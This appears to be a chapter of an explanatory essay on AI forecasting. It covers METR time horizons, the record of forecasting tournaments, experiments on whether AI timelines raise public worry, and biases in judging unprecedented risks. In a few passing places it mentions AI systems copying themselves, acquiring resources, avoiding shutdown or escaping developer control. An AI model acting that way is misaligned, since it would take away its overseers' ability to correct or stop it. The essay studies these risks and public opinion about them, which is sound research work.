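People who understand doubling can also underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who has since joined METR, predicted the 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the year's end. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent growth looked faster than that trend. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in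 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra had applied the doubling correctly and allowed for a faster rate, but the allowance was too small.

### How far to trust the time horizon

The measurements are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are the main difficulty, because they are expensive to set and time. METR's set includes 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but only five were timed with real people, and the rest relied on estimates. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

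The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for failed human attempts and uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true doubling time could still differ if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

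Doubling the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth in earlier years, but it can't explain recent gains, because today's models are well past 30 minutes.

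### The forecasting record

Comparing old forecasts with what happened is a better test of whether people underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

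Some questions asked how well AI would do by the middle of 2025 on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute reported in September 2025 how probable the forecasters had thought the results that came about:

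| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result by mid-2025 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result by mid-2025 | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuaLITY result by mid-2025 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were invited because of their earlier record, but they did worse than the experts on all four. They usually start from how often similar things have happened in the past, which may work poorly when a technology is speeding up.

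The four underestimates are not independent pieces of evidence. All of them depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who got that wrong would get all four wrong. The tournament also ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Participants overestimated progress in making cheap green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so a general tendency to underestimate technological growth would not explain their errors.

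Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after ChatGPT became famous. In November and December 2025, the LEAP survey asked about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by solving five of 15 problems, though with so few problems, luck could have played a part. Some forecasters had expected faster progress, including a quarter of the superforecasters, who predicted at least 60% by 2030.

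The surprise was larger in mathematics. In 2025, LEAP's median forecast gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

If the panel had spread its 60% chance of the event happening by 2040 evenly over the years, it would have given only about a 5% chance by November 2026. Someone who expected AI to keep improving would have put even less of the probability in the first year or so. This one surprise proves little and doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong, but together with the benchmark results, it suggests that even well-informed people have recently expected too little of AI on problems whose answers can be checked.

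### Reasons to expect slower progress

Doubling is not a law of nature, however, and extending a curve forever is the opposite error from exponential growth bias. Meikle's imaginary disease runs out of people to infect on the thirty-fourth day. The world speed record for aircraft rose from the speed of a bicycle to more than 2,000 miles per hour in about seventy years, but the record for crewed jets has not changed since 1976. Someone who extended that curve in 1976 would have expected intercontinental passenger flights to take minutes by now.

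Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of an S looks like an exponential. METR considered fitting such a curve to the time horizon but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling, so the measurements are little help in predicting when the doubling will stop. Someone who thinks it will stop soon needs a separate argument, such as a shortage of electricity or money, and so does someone who thinks it will continue for ten more years.

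*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that abilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI doing the research itself, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic required METR to redact some of the evidence.

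Past enthusiasm about AI is another reason for caution. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, almost regardless of when the prediction was made. The early researchers understood exponential growth, but they had seen computers do algebra, which is hard for people, and wrongly assumed that seeing and walking would be easier.

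Some of the evidence for rapid AI progress in Meikle's dissertation dated quickly. Its examples include Uber's self-driving cars in Pittsburgh and IBM's Watson, which had identified the same treatments as doctors for 99% of a group of cancer patients. Uber gave up developing self-driving cars in 2020, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Other companies later produced driverless taxis and capable medical AI, so a reader who discounted these examples in 2018 would have underestimated the technology despite being right about the products.

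### Benchmarks and real work

AI does much worse at ordinary work than at tests, which gives today's doubters a stronger case than general scepticism. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success that a computer can check, while most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, Naam projected 26.7 hours from benchmarks, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

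Naam made the projection by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. Critics have questioned both the conversion and whether some of the companies' tasks were possible. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI ability.

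The internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are very uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs its models. An AI that finishes nearly half of such long tasks but can't reach 80% success on 15-minute tasks is unreliable in a way that few human workers are, since a programmer who can do an afternoon's work unaided seldom fails at small jobs.

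Progress can be fast even when performance at real work lags far behind benchmarks. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance at real work doubled as fast as the time horizon has, it would reach today's benchmark level in two to three years. Naam thinks it is doubling more slowly, because between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, and the gap widened. Four months at one company is a short record for judging a trend, but if the pattern continues, extrapolating the time horizon will mislead people about AGI.

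The same forecast can look too fast or too slow depending on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes a rapid rise to superintelligence, implied task lengths more than 100 times those Naam found in the companies' data. Mowshowitz looks instead at how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and considers events several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because AI might greatly accelerate research by doing the parts a computer can check while people still choose the problems.

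Judgment does seem to lag. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics but hard when nobody can say for years whether a decision was good. Whether skill in areas like mathematics will carry over to such decisions is one of the main unsettled questions about how close AGI is.

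### Ability and effect on society

Even if an AI could do a job, it might take a long time to change how that job is done. METR cautions that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR's test tasks suit a newcomer who knows nothing of the project, while an experienced employee relies on years of unrecorded conversations and habits. Businesses also have to reorganise, just as American factory owners had to redesign whole buildings before electric motors paid off. Those motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, and took about two more decades to reach half.

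Elena, the pharmacist, may be thinking of this kind of delay when she says that AI won't change much in her lifetime. If she means that pharmacies will adopt it slowly, the history of electricity supports her view, and a graph of time horizons gives her little reason to change it. But slow adoption is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because an AI could escape its developers' control while still in the laboratory, long before any pharmacy used it.

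## Whether believing AI is near makes people more worried

There is little evidence so far that learning how fast AI is improving makes people worry more about it, though people who already worry often assume it would. In the main experiment on the question, people who read that AI would transform work within two years were generally no more worried about their jobs than people who read that it would take decades. Skilled forecasters who agree that powerful AI will probably arrive this century still differ more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

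To find out whether believing AGI is near makes people more worried, researchers have to vary what people hear about when it will arrive and then measure how worried they are. An ordinary opinion poll isn't enough. Even if it found that worried people expect AGI sooner, the belief might be causing the worry, the worry might be making an early date seem more likely, or the same news stories might be causing both.

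### Menon and Zhang's experiment

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, reports a March 2024 experiment that randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. They were told that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on their group. The fourth group, the control, read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how much they worried about losing work. They also rated policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

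Reading an earlier date generally did not increase people's worry about job loss or their support for the policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a date, taken together, were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but wanted the same policies.

Accounts of the study differ on which date worried people most. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people who read the 2060 date worried more about losing their jobs within the next decade than people who read the 2026 date. That would be odd, since a 2060 forecast should, if anything, make job losses in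 the next ten years seem less likely.

Chance could easily produce this pattern. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. The margin of error on a comparison between two groups would then be 1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.11 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. If every date raised worry by about that much, one date's effect could reach statistical significance while the other two just missed it. The result is therefore weak evidence that people find a distant date more frightening than a near one. But if the 2026 date had frightened people badly, a study of this size would very probably have detected it.

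A more serious limitation is that reading the dates hardly changed people's estimates of when they would lose their jobs. The experiment therefore tested the effect of being told that AI is near, not of believing it. It is good evidence that a short text with an early date won't alarm the public, but much weaker evidence about how people would feel if they became convinced that AI is near.

Menon and Zhang also asked about jobs, not extinction. A nurse who expects a machine to take over her job may plan to retire before then, and many people's opinions about a basic income depend on what they think of taxes and welfare. Nobody could avoid extinction by retiring, and few people have settled opinions about how a government should prevent it. We can't tell from this experiment whether an early date would matter more for extinction than for jobs, or less because the whole idea seems far-fetched.

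Zhang had found something similar about jobs before ChatGPT existed (Berkman Klein Center, *no rage against machines*, 2019). In three experiments, making people more aware of workplace automation neither increased their support for policies to prepare workers for it nor reduced their opposition to globalisation.

### Distance and credibility

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. Someone who expects to lose a job next year may picture the conversation with the manager and the unpaid rent, while someone who expects it in 36 years may think only of "changes in the labour market". If vivid thoughts are also more worrying, an earlier date should cause more worry.

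This prediction has two steps, and recent evidence casts doubt on the first, that nearness makes people think more concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* reports a test run by many laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The researchers randomly assigned people to experiments on one of the four kinds of distance and made something seem close or far. Distance in time had an effect of between 0.003 and 0.16 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space and in likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. If making an event seem closer in time barely changes how people picture it, there is little reason to expect it to make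 them much more afraid.

Menon and Zhang suggest a simpler explanation, that the 2026 date was hard to believe. Their participants read in March 2024 that AI might replace nurses and teachers within about two years, and most could see no sign of this in their own workplaces. A forecast for 2060 may have seemed more reasonable. If so, an early date makes the danger seem more urgent but less credible, and the two effects roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but Menon and Zhang did not test it, which they could have done by varying who made the forecast or by asking people whether they believed it.

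Another possibility is that many people already expected an early date. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American expected AGI within two years, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. People who already expect AGI soon and want to stop it have less room to become more worried.

The same person could fit this description and also find 2026 too early to believe, though the two seem contradictory. Many people in that survey probably had something like a better chatbot in mind. They could expect one within two years and still laugh at the idea of a robot nurse.

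### A talk at Harvard

Listening to an hour of argument had more effect than reading a paragraph with a date in it, at least on people who chose to attend. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard University about why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions afterward.

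*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience members' answers to the same survey before and after the event. People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

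This was a smaller change than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The change also depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
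|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers had the most to learn, so it makes sense that their estimates changed most. Only two self-described experts (20%) lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts tend to become less worried. Kestin and Soares also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so someone impressed by the talk might have concluded in hindsight that they had known very little before.

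There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed with a different speaker or with no speaker at all. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped to hear, although the polling was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator wrote up the results themselves. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees, including 40 who answered only the first survey and may have been less impressed.

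The audience was also far from typical. People who think the subject is nonsense are unlikely to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate was already 50% before anyone spoke, whereas the median AI researcher gave 5% to a similar question in 2023. The researchers were not asked to assume that development would proceed unimpeded, which may explain part of the difference.

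The effect might not last. Before the talk, people who had already heard a great deal about these arguments did not give significantly different estimates from newcomers. If the arguments made people permanently more worried, the experienced group's estimates should have been higher. Perhaps that group had once been more alarmed and had calmed down, or had since heard good counterarguments. Newcomers may also have come only if they were already unusually worried. Surveying the same people a few months later would help to decide between these explanations.

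The event is also weak evidence on whether believing that AI is near makes people worried. Soares was arguing mainly that advanced AI would be dangerous, and the survey had no question about when people expected it. Of the five judgments, the talk seems to have affected the third (whether a catastrophe is likely) more than the second (whether AGI can come soon).

### Seeing what AI can do

A demonstration might persuade people when a forecast doesn't, because they can see the evidence for themselves. But using AI can also reassure people. In a study of working-age people in Britain, those who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI. They were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, and they did not think their own jobs were at greater risk. A chatbot that helps write covering letters and sometimes gets dates wrong is not very frightening, and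 people who use it every day may judge future systems by it.

Using generative AI at work does not seem to make much difference to Americans' fears either. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that US workers saw, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. That is high for so short a period, so people can evidently expect serious disruption soon without much direct experience of the technology.

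Neither of these studies tests what would happen if people saw the most capable systems at work. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, was designed to randomly assign people to one of three video conditions, and video may persuade better than text. It would also record whether participants signed up to improve their skills, which is more informative than a stated opinion. However, its main outcomes concern jobs, incomes, inequality and regulation, so even a large effect on them would not show whether people became more worried about extinction.

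### Why an early date may not change the risk

Someone can also reasonably accept that AGI is near and stay calm, because the date is only one factor in the chance of catastrophe. Elena's overall estimate of 4.5% included a 50% chance that AGI, if possible, would arrive in the period she had in mind. If she became certain of this after seeing a graph of AI progress, her estimate would double to 9%, and no further news about the date could raise it.

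Her neighbour had put the chance of arrival at 10%, so the same graph raises the neighbour's overall estimate tenfold, from 0.09% to 0.9%, which is still a tenth of Elena's. Since they now agree about when AGI will come, their remaining difference is entirely about whether it is safe.

An early arrival can also make AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe, because it leaves less time to prepare. But someone who thinks engineers will solve the safety problems as they build the system doesn't have this reason to worry. Someone else could consistently expect AGI only in the 2080s and still think it will probably kill everyone.

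### Accurate forecasters and their estimates of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how accurately participants in its 2022 tournament forecast short-term events with their estimates of risks up to 2100. Across the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by September 2025, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is a partial test of whether knowing how fast AI is moving makes people worried, because if it did, one might expect the best forecasters of AI to be the most worried about extinction.

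This is weaker evidence than it seems. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so a participant could score well without knowing much about AI. The groups of participants also differed little in accuracy. If the scores mostly reflect luck, they will not correlate with anything, even if skill does.

The answers about AI alone point slightly the other way. The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. The AI experts were also more worried, with a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. But this compares only two groups, which also differed in training, in the people they talked to and in how they make forecasts.

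Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check how accurate a forecaster is about AGI, and they propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would show who is good at predicting AI's abilities, but the 2022 results suggest they might not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that people in the tournament who were more worried about AI also tended to give higher risk estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons, and even catastrophes with no obvious connection to AI. The paper takes this as a sign of general pessimism among the experts, who may not get the feedback in their work that would correct it. The pattern would also appear if superforecasters were too optimistic about everything, which the paper considers less likely. Or there may be no bias, since people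 who think modern societies are fragile have reason to expect more deaths from any kind of shock.

### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

The institute paid the tournament's participants for good arguments, so they had an incentive to persuade one another. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI.

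The institute tested this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, and they still disagreed enormously about the risk:

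| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both groups thought it would very probably arrive this century. Dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives a rough estimate of how likely it thought catastrophe would be if such AI arrived, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Convincing the sceptics that powerful AI was certain to arrive by 2100 would therefore have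 raised their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to only about 0.13%.

The groups did disagree about how long AI would take to go from outperforming people at most mental work to controlling the future. The sceptics expected this to take a very long time, perhaps centuries, while the concerned group thought AI would take over within a few decades. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Many of the sceptics still thought AI was dangerous, but they expected the worst of the danger to be far away. Over a thousand years, and counting harms such as widespread misery as well as extinction, the two groups' forecasts were fairly close.

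The definition of catastrophe widened the gap somewhat. An event counted only if it caused extinction or if, for at least a million years, it kept the world's population below a million or its economy below a trillion dollars a year. A world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would not qualify, although many people would call it an existential catastrophe. But the groups also disagreed widely about the chance that AI would kill most of humanity, so the definition explains only part of the disagreement.

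Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

estimate now = (chance of yes) × (estimate if yes) + (chance of no) × (estimate if no)

For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might think there is a 20% chance of a "yes", which would raise their estimate to 3.37%, and an 80% chance of a "no", which would lower it to 0.41%. Even after a "yes", the sceptic's estimate would be well below the concerned group's starting estimate.

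One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Progress in many other AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects mattered less. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would take more notice of real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which rising test scores do not provide.

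Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that humans wiped out many less intelligent species. However, these participants were not typical of either side. The institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of the concerned group.

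The project also coincided with a burst of news about AI, as OpenAI had just released GPT-4. If signs of rapid progress made people more worried, the concerned participants should have raised their estimates, but none did, and six of the 11 lowered them. Three of those six said that policymakers and the public were starting to take the danger seriously.

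## How people judge small probabilities and events without precedent

People find it hard to judge the chance of something that has never happened, because they have no past cases to count. They tend to go by how easily they can picture it and by the worst similar event they remember. When an expert states a small probability, some people give it several times its proper weight and others treat it as zero. It is also unclear whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is small. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put it at 5%, while skilled forecasters have given figures less than a tenth as high.

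### Estimating without past cases

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count. If a river has flooded in 10 of the past 100 years, the chance of a flood next year is roughly 10%. A count of zero doesn't make an event impossible, so statisticians need another rule. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one for an event that has not happened in n tries and about which we know nothing else:

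chance that it happens on the next try = 1 / (n + 2)

Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of extinction in the next century of about 1 in 3,000. That is a rough guide to long-standing dangers, such as asteroids, but not to new ones. Nobody has yet built AGI, so n is zero and the rule gives a chance of one half, which is just its starting assumption. Even the figure of 1 in 3,000 may be too low, because anyone who can look back on human history belongs to a species that survived, however lucky it was. Yudkowsky mentions one possible near miss, the eruption of the Toba volcano about 75,000 years ago, which may have left only a few thousand people alive.

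Most people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. When asked whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter, most people choose the first, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", but more words have R as their third letter. The same shortcut distorts people's sense of danger. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each kind of death.

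People tend to treat the worst disaster they remember as the worst that can happen. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates attributed weak precautions on flood plains to "the inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". People seemed to plan only for losses no larger than those from recent floods. Later researchers found that dams and levees could make this worse. Floods became rarer, so people took fewer precautions, and the floods that still came did so much damage that average yearly damage rose.

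Even careful people can acquire this false ceiling. Someone who lives beside a river for thirty years has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of never seeing a flood that comes once a century on average. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment with a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses $10.20 on average, yet an investor has a 55% chance of thirty gains in a row.

The AI harms that most people know about so far include fraud and bad advice. If Elena, the pharmacist, assumes these are the worst AI can do, she is reasoning as the people on the flood plains did. Her evidence is weaker than theirs, because the river stays much the same from year to year and AI does not. She would still be wrong to disregard the record completely. Airlines became safe because engineers kept finding and fixing faults, and a similar record in AI would be a reason for confidence in new systems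 that resembled the old ones.

Hindsight can also make warnings look more reliable than they are, because people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% thought it so likely that the city had been negligent. Engineers had warning signs about the seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but Yudkowsky points out that preventing the accident would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious. Anyone who cites ignored warnings as a reason to listen to warnings about AI should also count the warnings that came to nothing.

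### Detailed stories and broad events

When people can't count cases, they often turn to stories, and added detail can make a story more convincing. Professional analysts have made the same mistake as the undergraduates who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. At an international congress on forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The second group gave significantly higher figures, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

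People make this error even when it can cost them money. In another experiment, 125 students picked a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Whenever the longer sequence turns up, so does the shorter one, yet 65% of the students chose the longer one because it looked more typical of a die that is mostly green.

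If a scenario about AI has ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A reader who finds every step reasonable may feel much more confident than that. But refuting one scenario doesn't rule out a catastrophe, because it could happen in another way. Yudkowsky notes, however, that a prediction listing several alternative causes sounds awkward.

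People's preference for specific stories can also distort the precautions they take. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised the US government for guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism while taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A government could make a similar mistake with AI by guarding against one famous scenario, such as a rogue system stealing nuclear codes, and neglecting measures that would help in many scenarios.

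### Science fiction

Much of what people picture when they think of an AI disaster comes from films. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* give people a familiar way to imagine losing control of AI, but also make the idea seem to belong with superhero villains rather than in a serious policy debate.

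Films about dangerous AI could plausibly make the risk seem either more likely or less likely. According to the availability heuristic, an outcome that people can easily picture should seem more likely. But people usually remember where the picture came from. If someone asks Elena whether AI could turn on its makers, she may think at once of a robot with glowing red eyes, and then of the screenwriter who invented it. She might have listened more patiently if she had never seen the film.

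Trippenbach and colleagues do not test this account, which as it stands could explain a frightened public as easily as an amused one. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning people to watch a film about rogue AI or a film about something else, then asking everyone how likely they think rogue AI is.

A danger's appearance in fiction is no evidence for or against it, however films affect people's beliefs. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made real ones possible. Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invasion from Mars, which have not come true.

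### Viewers of *The Day After*

The best evidence on whether a vivid picture of catastrophe changes what people do comes from nuclear war. On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in the Midwest. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win the public over, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would.

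On the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, researchers telephoned 510 Americans before the film began and 418 after it ended. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reported no change in support for a nuclear freeze or in how likely or severe people thought a nuclear war would be. The one clear shift favoured President Reagan, whose officials had suggested that Americans could survive such a war. The share of people who would not say whether Reagan or Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. Chance alone can produce differences of six points in samples of this size, so the survey could have missed a small change of opinion.

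*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) gave people longer to react and found more changes. It surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war on their minds more, thought themselves less likely to survive one, were less keen to survive it, and had less faith that they personally could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the images.

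Few people seem to have acted on these intentions. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the many studies of the film and found that none showed a change in the policies people preferred. The extra attention faded after several weeks. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups, but mainly to ask for information. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, looked at communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Overpeck describes a stronger response, including so many calls to the White House that the operators needed a day to count them. But even ten thousand calls would be only one for every ten thousand viewers.

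Surveys suggest that *The Day After* drew attention to nuclear war and made people gloomier about it. This is a more modest effect than Trippenbach and colleagues describe when they cite it as a film that changed both opinion and policy. Fiske explains the effect by a general rule that when an issue becomes prominent, people feel and act more strongly in the direction they already favoured. Reagan is an example. He wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed", and it helped to convince him that nobody could win a nuclear war. Overpeck reports that Reagan responded by speeding up research into the missile shield he had announced eight months earlier, and went on placing new missiles in Europe.

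A film about AI might change more minds. Fiske notes that 77% of Americans already supported a nuclear freeze by both superpowers, so support had little room to grow, and most people had lived with the idea of nuclear war for decades. Opinions about AI policy are newer and probably less firm.

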